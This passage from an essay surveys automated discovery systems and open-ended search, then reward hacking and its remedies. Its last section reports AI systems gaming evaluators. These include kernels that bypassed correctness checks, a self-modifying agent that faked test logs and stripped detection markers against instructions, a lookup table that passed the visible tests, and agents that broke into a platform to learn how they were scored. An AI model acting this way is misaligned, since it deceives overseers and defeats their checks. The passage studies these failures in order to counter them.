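AlphaEvolve also used Gemini models to speed up Gemini's own training. It improved a kernel used in that training, which is a small program that runs directly on an AI chip. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The automated search took days, whereas engineers had previously spent months on this kind of tuning.

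Novikov and colleagues report that they tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and that it matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried it on 67 problems and published the failures along with the successes. It again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. In 11 dimensions, for instance, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868.

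One of these systems' most impressive results concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a way to build small Kakeya sets in a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at a prime number, and the method works for infinitely many primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the method works and derived a formula for the size of the sets. A third, AlphaProof, put the proof in a form that a computer can check. The improvement over earlier sets affects only the minor terms of the formula. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked it by hand.

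AlphaEvolve needed hints on other problems. It could not beat a record of 2.6571 for difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number in a range, until the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. It then lowered the figure to 2.6390. On a related grid problem, it found only inferior constructions until the researchers told it that a particular better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. When asked for a general way to overlap thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible, it did worse than the known method until the prompt mentioned that method.

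Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The success rates apply only to problems that people could express as a score, which excludes most theorems.

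### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a search. The system stores what it learns about a problem in the database, and this reaches the model only through the prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which instead trains the model on its own attempts during the search. In each round, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions to one problem, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A run of 50 rounds produces 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. The researchers keep the best solution and don't need the trained model to be good at anything else.

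Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong aim when only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover's training objective is equivalent, for a fixed β, to raising

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward)),

where a larger β puts more weight on the highest rewards. Suppose one version of the model always scores 1.0, while another scores 0.9 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 1.5 in the other. The second has the lower average, 0.906 against 1.0. With β at 10, however, the formula gives it 1.06 against 1.0, so training favours the version that occasionally produces something exceptional.

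On the analysis problem in the table, TTT-Discover lowered the score from AlphaEvolve's 1.5032 to 1.50287. It started from scratch and got no hints during the run. Early attempts adjusted the heights step by step and reached about 1.510. Later ones used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to reach about 1.504. The last gains came from concentrating on the positions where the total was close to its peak.

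How much the training helps varies widely by problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew 25,600 independent attempts from the untrained model. On a number-theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924. The best of these attempts reached 0.380906, and training reached 0.380876, so more than a third of the improvement over AlphaEvolve came from sampling a different model many times. In a contest to write a fast kernel for Nvidia's H100 chip, the untrained model's best kernel took 5,390 microseconds, the trained model's took 1,161, and the best human entry took 1,371. TTT-Discover made no advance on packing circles into a square or on a second analysis problem, and in another kernel contest it did no better than the top human.

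Training a large model for every problem is expensive, and a good idea can get a low score just because the model coded it badly. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between two models. A small model suggests in words what to change, a much stronger model writes the code, and only the small one learns from the score. *PACEvolve++* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. On a task of packing irregular pieces, Jiang and colleagues' method scored 91.89, against 89.10 for the best human solution and 78.36 for OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, using the same code-writing model. The comparison with OpenEvolve somewhat favours the new method, which made 3,840 attempts while OpenEvolve ran for 500 iterations. In a separate test with a weaker code-writer, training only the small model cost 58 per cent less than training the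 large one and scored almost as well.

Others have kept the model fixed and made the evaluator stricter. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) used teams of Gemini 4 agents to redesign quantum algorithms and verified the solutions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The redesigns reduced the computation needed for one fusion energy simulation by a factor of 11.8 and made a common routine 290 times faster. These gains are much larger than AlphaEvolve's on famous mathematical constants, probably in part because fewer people had already spent years optimizing the quantum routines.

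### What a person still has to supply

All these systems need someone to choose a *representation*, the form in which candidates are written. In their first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function. It found highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. Restricting the candidates to step functions made later problems of this kind manageable. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that this dependence is a basic limit, because the deepest advances often introduce a new concept that is needed to write down the solution. A search through graphs, for example, depends on someone having already invented the idea of a graph.

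The *evaluator* has to be trustworthy and give partial credit. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than a count of those that touch, which gives no credit for a near miss. Setting up a problem took Georgiev and colleagues a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues always got much better results when the user was a specialist in the problem.

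The last requirement is a *budget*. Access is no longer the main obstacle. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), and the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. TTT-Discover's attempts cost about two cents each, but that price covers only the model's work, not the evaluator's test of each attempt. If each test were a week-long laboratory experiment, running 25,600 of them one after another would take almost 500 years.

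## How can a machine be rewarded for open-ended discovery?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems raise a score that someone fixed in advance. This works when each improvement in the score is a step towards the invention, but many inventions depended on steps that looked like progress towards something else. Engineers used vacuum tubes to amplify telephone and radio signals for about three decades before anyone built a computer from them. A funder rewarding progress towards a computer in 1910 would have paid for better gears for mechanical calculators, not better vacuum tubes.

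*Open-ended search* has no fixed final target and keeps producing new artefacts that an observer can learn from. In principle, it could find the vacuum tube. But nearly everything a machine could make is useless, so a machine without a particular target needs some other reward to guide which candidates it keeps.

### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate what they call a deceptive reward with a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together. A reward for moving your fingers towards freedom would teach you to pull harder. Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious goals are especially likely to have deceptive rewards, because nobody knows the intermediate steps well enough to reward them.

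Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate whose behaviour is *x* is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] ÷ k,

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. Suppose *k* is 3. A candidate whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3 and 4 scores 3, while an outlier at distances 20, 30 and 40 scores 30. The search builds on the outlier, even if it is worse at everything.

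Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network steers the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and an evolutionary algorithm alters the network. One set of runs rewarded robots for finishing closer to the goal, and another rewarded them for finishing in novel positions. The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, so robots have to score much lower on closeness for a while before one can reach it.

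| Reward | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty of finishing position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average, compared with 56,334 for the goal-based reward. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding robots at random. This is good evidence that a target can hinder a search, because the goal was set before the search began and only the reward differed.

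The results in the last column are less encouraging for an inventing machine. That maze had two outer walls removed, so a robot could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. The space of possible inventions is probably more like this open maze than the enclosed one, because most things anyone could build would be new but useless.

Novelty search also relies on a person to say which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal and so count as the same. A much longer description, which recorded 200 positions along each robot's route, did no significant harm.

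A related experiment with pictures is weaker evidence. On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. *NOVELEAT* recounts that Kenneth Stanley and Brian Woolley (2011) set some of these pictures as targets for an evolutionary algorithm, which failed to reproduce them to the same standard. But the algorithm had a much harder task than the users, who never needed to reach any particular picture and might have been just as pleased with thousands of others.

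### Paying for what the agent learns

Random noise is always new, so a reward for novelty can be a reward for noise. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes paying an agent for learning instead. The agent stores everything it has observed and has a *compressor*, a program that records the same history in fewer bits by exploiting patterns in it. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives

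reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the number of bits needed to record the history. Both compressors have to work on the same history, or the agent could earn rewards just by moving on to simpler data.

An agent might watch a lamp flash on or off 1,000 times. If it knows of no pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to record the sequence. If it discovers that the sequence repeats every ten flashes, it needs only those ten flashes and a short rule, perhaps 50 bits in total.

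| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp with a pattern it has not yet noticed | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| The same lamp, once it knows the pattern | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A room it already knows to be dark | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A lamp that flashes at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent gets no reward for watching pure noise, however long it watches, because no compressor can shorten noise. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. Such an agent would watch the random lamp forever, because it would keep guessing wrong about half the time. In 1991, Schmidhuber began rewarding improvement in prediction instead.

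In this scheme, a discovery is an unusually large reduction in the space needed to record what the agent has observed. Newton's law of gravity is short, and it shortens the record of every falling apple. The scheme suits science better than invention, because it rewards the agent for understanding its observations, whether or not anybody can use the result. An agent could spend years finding regularities that are real but trivial, such as patterns in wallpaper.

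The reward also depends on what the compressor can learn. The digits of π look random to a statistical learner, although a short program generates all of them. An agent that can't find the program gets no reward for studying the digits and will give up on them as it would on noise. A hard scientific problem can also look like noise for a long time before anyone makes progress on it. In practice, testing each new compressor on the whole history also takes time, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

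### Letting the machine set its own tasks

A machine could also invent problems for itself and count each solution as progress. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a system that searches for a new task and a modified problem solver together, and accepts the pair only if it can demonstrate that

1. the old solver cannot do the new task,
2. the new solver can, and
3. the new solver can still do every earlier task.

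The search first tries pairs that are simple and quick to check, using a version of Levin's universal search. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task. As the repertoire grows, many easy tasks no longer qualify because the current solver can already do them without practice.

The three conditions don't require a task to be worth doing. "When you see 7138, answer blue" qualifies if the solver doesn't already give that answer, and there is an endless supply of such tasks. Schmidhuber expects limited memory to end this eventually, since a solver with full memory can take on new tasks only by finding common code for old ones. He also lists greediness as a drawback, because PowerPlay always takes the easiest addition and may put off a hard task that would be worth much more later. Self-made tasks also don't necessarily help with the tasks people care about, and Schmidhuber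 says they may even slow the search for solutions to those.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tested a related idea in a simulation of two-legged robots on obstacle courses. POET starts with one untrained agent on flat ground and repeats three steps.

1. It alters the courses on which agents do well, discards new versions that are too easy or too hard, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
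2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses, and replaces an agent with a copy of any other that does better there.

An agent solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points. A new course enters the population only if its agent already scores between 50 and 300 on it, so the agent has something left to learn but doesn't start from nothing.

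When Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on three of the courses that POET had created and solved, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Falling over costs 100 points, so the agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still. Training agents on a sequence of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target also failed on the hardest courses, even with as much training as POET had used. POET itself solved none of the hardest courses when the researchers turned off the exchange of agents between courses.

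In one example from POET, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, kept tripping, and after several hundred rounds learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied this agent back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Training on the stumps had led the agent to a better way of walking on flat ground.

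The comparison with direct training somewhat favours POET, because the researchers chose the test courses from those POET had already solved. POET might never have reached a course picked in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a chosen target. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a cure for a particular disease.

POET also ran out of new kinds of course, because its designers described every course by a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a neural network that can draw much more varied terrain. It also measures novelty without any knowledge of terrain, by comparing how the same agents rank on different courses. Suppose three agents finish first, second and third on flat ground. A course on which they finish in the same order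 has a distance of 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. Stumps might reverse the order, because the third agent lifts one leg, which wastes effort on flat ground but helps it clear stumps. The distance would then be about 1.4, the maximum for three agents.

This measure could work in almost any field where agents can attempt tasks and get scores, but someone has to decide how the scoring works. In both versions of POET, the researchers wrote the rule that rewards walking forward. The system can keep inventing obstacle courses indefinitely, but it can't invent other kinds of things, such as a bicycle.

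In 2019 Jeff Clune, who helped develop POET, proposed a more ambitious project called *AI-generating algorithms*. These would learn their own network designs, learning methods and training environments, and might develop from simple beginnings into general intelligence. POET is a small example of the part that generates environments. The proposal bears on premise 4 of the argument for self-improvement, because a better learning method improves the system that does the improving. But someone still has to choose the problems used to judge that system, as in any search for a better inventor.

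### Who decides what is interesting?

An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can learn to collect two, then three, and make measurable progress each time. People immediately find this boring, but nobody has managed to write down why. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The system first finds tasks on which the agent is making progress. It then gives the model a list of what the agent can already do and prompts it to pick the interesting tasks from those that remain. In simulated worlds full of repetitive tasks, agents trained this way learned more than agents that practised tasks at random or chose them by learning progress alone.

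The name stands for "models of human notions of interestingness", and the method is limited by those human notions. A language model learns from what people have written about what they found interesting, so it can reject the hundredth variation on collecting wood. It is much less clear that it would have recognised an important idea that most experts of the time thought worthless. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the model is a judge and not a verifier, and a system trained against a judge for long enough may learn to get high scores without finding anything interesting.

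Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), defined what such a system should achieve without saying how to build it. An observer watches a sequence of artefacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both

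- *novel*: for a fixed t, artefacts further in the future keep getting harder to predict, so that for every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T); and
- *learnable*: for a fixed T, seeing more of the history helps, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Someone who has read ten issues of a good journal might predict the eleventh with an error of 3 and the twentieth with an error of 6. The journal is novel because later issues are harder to predict. It is also learnable if reading the issues in between would have reduced the error on the twentieth to 3. Noise is not learnable because seeing more of it never improves the predictions, and a journal that kept reprinting the same issue would not be novel because later issues would be no harder to predict.

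The definition is useful because it separates two properties that the word "creative" usually combines, but it has gaps as a reward. The conditions concern an endless sequence, so no finite run can prove that a system meets them. They also leave the value of the artefacts to whoever chooses the observer and the measure of error, so a stream of increasingly elaborate chess puzzles could meet them as well as a stream of medicines. If a machine's inventions became too advanced for people to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended for human observers under this definition, even if its inventions kept improving.

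### Letting the world supply the reward

David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, would rely much less on judgements of what is interesting. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that AI systems trained on human data, and rewarded according to human opinion, cannot go far beyond what people already know. If an expert rates plans without trying them, the system never discovers one that works better than the expert expects. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences. A health assistant might be rewarded according to a user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent according to carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. Human feedback could still adjust which measurements count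 and by how much.

AlphaZero is the best precedent. Silver's team gave it only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In 2026, Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, set out to extend this approach from games to knowledge in general, with a system that makes discoveries without human data.

Board games, however, are unusually favourable. The rules provide an exact simulator, every game ends with a clear result, and an opponent that improves at the same rate automatically keeps the difficulty suitable, whereas chemistry has no opponent to do this. In a related objection, Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an intelligence that writes poetry or invents mathematics. A system without human data would also have to do without the training that, according to Achille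 and Soatto, makes searching for programs practical.

An agent can't use persuasion to raise a grounded reward such as a thermometer reading, but the reward can still be deceptive, meaning that pursuing it leads the agent away from the goal. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, the distance to the goal was an exact measurement of a real consequence, yet rewarding agents for getting closer failed in 37 of 40 runs. Rewarding only the final result avoids this problem, but almost every early attempt then earns nothing, so the agent can't tell which ones to build on. Grounded rewards therefore probably need to be combined with one of the other designs, to decide what to try while the measurements are still uninformative.

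*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding a single measurable quantity that has no upper limit, such as storage space or social media followers, so that the system always has a reason to learn new skills. This keeps the reward from running out, but it rewards the system for acquiring resources, so the system would have no reason to discover anything that did not bring in more of them.

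### Missing concepts and missing verifiers

Cao and Yang argue that two obstacles keep current systems from open-ended discovery. One, which they call the *vocabulary gap*, is that systems recombine concepts that people have supplied but rarely form new ones and keep them for later use. For example, they say that no current system, if it had never been exposed to mathematics, would come up with the concept of number when shown five apples, seven chairs and three people.

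They also give a test of whether a new concept is worth having. The concept must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and it must make some task solvable that was too hard for the available search budget. Suppose a concept takes 50 bits to define and shortens the solutions to ten tasks from 100 bits each to 60. The total, including the definition, falls from 1,000 bits to 650, so the concept meets the first requirement. It meets the second if the search can now solve an eleventh task that it could not solve before with the same budget.

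The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging a new concept before anyone knows what it will be good for. Sometimes a standard exists but is slow to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials. In harder cases, existing standards cannot measure the concept's value. Entropy, for example, became important because it let physicists ask new questions whose answers showed how useful it was, not because it scored well on a measure they already used.

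In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) describe the same difficulty in laboratory research. If two theories predict the same result for every measurement a laboratory can make, generating more theories won't help, and somebody has to invent a different measurement. Yang and colleagues want systems that can revise the question, the variables and the evaluator, with outside evidence as the check. They have a stake in this because they are building one. Their main evidence is GALILEO, a drug-discovery system in which laboratory results changed the choice of targets and tests over five rounds of optimisation and led to a reusable design rule for peptides. This is much closer to real science than an obstacle course, but they accept that a system for one field does not establish the general claim.

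None of the reward designs closes both gaps, though they fall short in different places.

| Design | Does it form new concepts? | Does it verify their worth? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Not as concepts; it collects new behaviours, as described by a person | No, it rewards difference alone |
| Compression progress | Yes, if they shorten the record of past experience | Only for experience so far, not for future uses |
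| PowerPlay | To some extent, by reusing code from earlier solutions | It checks that a task is new and solved, not that it matters |
| POET | It forms new tasks, within a kind that people chose | By fixed rules for difficulty and performance |
| OMNI | It picks out tasks, and the agent learns skills | By a judgement learned from human writing |
| Hughes and colleagues' definition | It sets a standard for output, with no method | It leaves worth to the observer |
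| Grounded reward | It has no specific mechanism, but pays for concepts that lead to better results | Yes, for anything people already know how to measure |
| Unbounded quantity | Only as a by-product of acquiring more | No, it measures only the amount acquired |

Cao and Yang think that, of the existing frameworks, curiosity based on compression progress comes closest to assigning value to new concepts. They note that PowerPlay, POET and Clune's proposal abandon the fixed task, but that designers still supply most of the criteria for what is novel or interesting. They also rank systems by autonomy. AlphaEvolve is on the second-lowest level because its evaluator is fixed, and systems that build their own library of program fragments are one level higher. They place no system on the highest level, which is for systems that revise both their concepts and their standards.

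That verdict dates from July 2026, and its claim about vocabulary already looks less secure. OpenAI's matrix multiplication bound that October relied on new ideas that are hard to dismiss as recombinations of old ones. The claim about verifiers holds up better, because mathematicians had chosen the problem long before and the rules of proof had not changed.

When the real test is too slow, Cao and Yang suggest using a stand-in, such as how much a new idea compresses the existing data, and correcting it whenever real results arrive. They warn that a system rewarded on a stand-in will find ways to satisfy it without achieving anything of value. Lenat's Eurisko, for example, developed some rules that got credit for discoveries they had not made.

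## What happens when the reward is not what was meant?

A search raises whatever score the evaluator returns. If that score doesn't match what people meant, a strong enough search will usually exploit the difference. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without achieving what it stands for, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat. The antenna search would do this if it settled on a wire that works only in the simulator, and some of Eurisko's rules did it too.

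### Why searching harder can make things worse

Suppose every candidate invention has a true value V, and the evaluator gives it a score S = V + E, where E is an error. Count everything from the average candidate, so that V and E both average zero. If they are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the expected true value of a candidate is half its score. The reason is symmetry. Nothing distinguishes V from E except the label, so a score of 6 consists, on average, of 3 points of value and 3 of error. For unequal variances the rule is

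expected V, given S = S × var(V) ÷ [var(V) + var(E)].

This evaluator is right on average, but the candidate with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, because high scores tend to come with high errors. J. E. Smith and R. L. Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If both variances are 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average and is worth 2.3, while the best of a million scores 6.9 and is worth 3.4. Searching more widens the gap between score and value, but it still finds a better invention.

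That changes when the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. A bug in an evaluator can produce such errors if most candidates get roughly the right score but a rare one triggers the bug and scores far too high. Suppose the probability density of the error is proportional to 1/(1 + E²)², which also has a variance of 1. An error above 10 then occurs about once in 5,000 candidates, whereas a normal error that large would practically never occur.

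| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a candidate that scores 20 is probably worse than one that scores 3. A search through a million candidates would usually pick one with a score above 50 and an expected true value below 0.1, so it would do worse than a search through ten.

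The true values of inventions may have heavy tails too, since a few inventions are worth vastly more than the rest. If the true value V and the error E have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still works and the expected value is again half the score. The result depends on whether huge successes are rarer than huge errors. Candidates in real searches are also not independent, as they are in this model. Once an exploit has the top score in a database like AlphaEvolve's, the system is likely to use it as a parent for new candidates.

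### Four machines and their scores

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster kernels for common machine-learning operations. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard PyTorch software. The evaluator was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right output and then time it. But according to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found a memory exploit that let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, so some of the fastest kernels were bogus. Sakana apologised in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

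Those flaws greatly inflated the measured speed-ups. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana, 2025) reports that a newer system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from the same benchmark, but only 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were left out. One kernel appeared to be 124 times as fast as the original. Its task ended by converting a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, but the list had only one number, so the share was always 1 and the kernel output 1 without doing the calculation. Another kernel did the required work but appeared 51 times as fast because the PyTorch program it was compared with was wasteful.

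Sakana had released an archive of its original kernels, about 30,000 in all, and left other researchers to clean it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes taking the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems and, if it gamed the test, rejecting it and moving on to the next fastest.

Sakana AI met the problem again with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the results. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated the code as tested. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers around each use of a tool. In many runs the system delivered a real solution.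 In others it removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and one such version got a perfect score. The researchers caught these false successes because they kept a record of every change.

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, has measured how often this happens. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of its own research agent. The researchers asked different versions of the agent for kernels that would speed up neural network training, but the agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then tested the kernels in real training runs. They counted a kernel as a reward hack if it had looked more than 2 per cent faster but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

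The starting agent hacked in 55 per cent of cases, the final one in 32 per cent, and an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years in 39 per cent. The fall of more than 20 points is encouraging, since nobody had rewarded the system for it. The comparison with the human-built agent is much weaker evidence, because the test had only 38 combinations of kernel and training run, and the two agents differed by about three of them. The definition of hacking also includes innocent failures, such as a kernel that is fast alone but fits poorly into the surrounding program.

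The fourth machine had to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. *SpecBench*, a second Weco paper (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), included this among 30 large programming tasks for coding agents. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. On the compiler task, OpenAI's Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned answers Codex had worked out in advance with an existing compiler.

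| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search had already found the genuine compiler but selected the table because it scored higher, which is a small example of the heavy-tailed case.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. More often an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests whichever model they used, so the visible score couldn't show which programs worked. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but every model had a gap. Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code, and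 100 points among those with over 25,000. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the size of the gap only roughly.

### When agents share what they find

Agents can also try to learn how an evaluator works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation that August found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answers. Turing Post points out that OpenAI trained an internal model while agents had access to a shared message board, but that OpenAI did not disclose whether runs that used the board were used in later training. If they were, training would have reinforced whatever the agents had learned from the board that raised their rewards.

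Later runs inherited memory, tools and discoveries from earlier ones, according to Turing Post. If agents also pass on exploits, a larger community would have more chances to find an exploit that one agent in a thousand would find alone, and that exploit could then become common. That possibility weakens Hall's case for a community of machines, which relied on its members not all making the same mistakes.

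### What the remedies cost

*Hidden tests* are the most direct remedy. In AIDE², each agent used visible scores to improve its solutions, while the outer loop used hidden scores to choose between versions of the agent. A version that only fitted the visible scores therefore gained nothing. This may be why reward hacking fell, although Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible. The final agent also included a reminder in every coding prompt to its language model that private data would decide the score.

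Somebody has to write a second set of tests and keep it secret, and those tests become less reliable the more they are used. AIDE² produced 100 versions of its agent and kept the one with the best hidden grade, so that grade is also subject to the optimizer's curse. It took four further benchmarks to check whether the gain was real. Anthropic had a similar problem with automated researchers that could submit predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked. Unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed it only when set at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work, and a search with so little feedback can hardly improve anything.

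Showing the agents more tests is less reliable than hiding some. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. More searching did not reliably narrow the gap either, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on.

Flawed tests are also common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks and found that frontier models could hack 323 of them, about one in six, given only the task description. People usually repair such tasks by hand after someone exploits them. Zhong and colleagues propose hardening the tests in advance, with a loop that alternates between a hacker and a fixer. A clearer task description helps too. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports much more reward hacking on ambiguous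 programming problems, where the expected answer was sometimes arbitrary and an honest agent was unlikely to guess it.

*Repeated runs* reduce the effect of luck. In the calculation with normal errors, averaging four independent runs cuts the variance of the error to a quarter and raises the expected true value from half the score to 80 per cent of it, but requires four times as much testing. Socher's company evaluated its nanochat improvement with ten different random starting points, which is practical when each run takes only minutes. A lucky result does extra damage in self-improvement, because a system that wrongly accepts a rewrite then builds on it.

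Repeating a measurement does not correct for a bug that raises the score every time. Lange and colleagues timed each kernel 2,000 times, which measures speed very precisely but does not reveal whether a kernel skips most of the work.

With *several evaluators*, a bad candidate has to get past all of them. If three judges each miss one bad candidate in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in 125. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they still miss one in five. Lange and colleagues used language models as judges to check kernels for three kinds of fault before running them on a chip. The judges were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time on sets where guessing would score 50. They were useful as a filter, raising the share of working proposals by up to 30 per cent, but a careful search could get past them. Forty proposals for one task cost $4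 to $5 in model calls, a substantial part of which went on the judges.

A *formal proof* removes the error in checking if the checker is sound, but the statement it proves can still differ from what people wanted. The kernel that hard-coded the number 1 would pass a proof checker, because the task was flawed and 1 is the right answer for every input of that shape. A proof also takes far more work than a test, because somebody has to express the goal in a formal language and then find the proof. Nobody knows how to write the formal statement for a goal such as "a drug that works".

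That leaves *human audit*, which caught the worst cases here. An outsider exposed the AI CUDA Engineer, and Sakana's own staff noticed the missing markers. Socher's team had no career kernel specialists, so it worked with Nvidia to check its results for reward hacks, and he says that "pretty much all" of the results held up. Unlike a fixed test, people can notice a kind of cheating that nobody anticipated. But experts are scarce and review slowly, and agents already write more code than any developer can properly review. Audits will therefore have to focus on a few results, and the highest scores are the obvious place to start, because heavy-tailed errors are concentrated there.

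### Do strong evaluators produce strong self-improvement?

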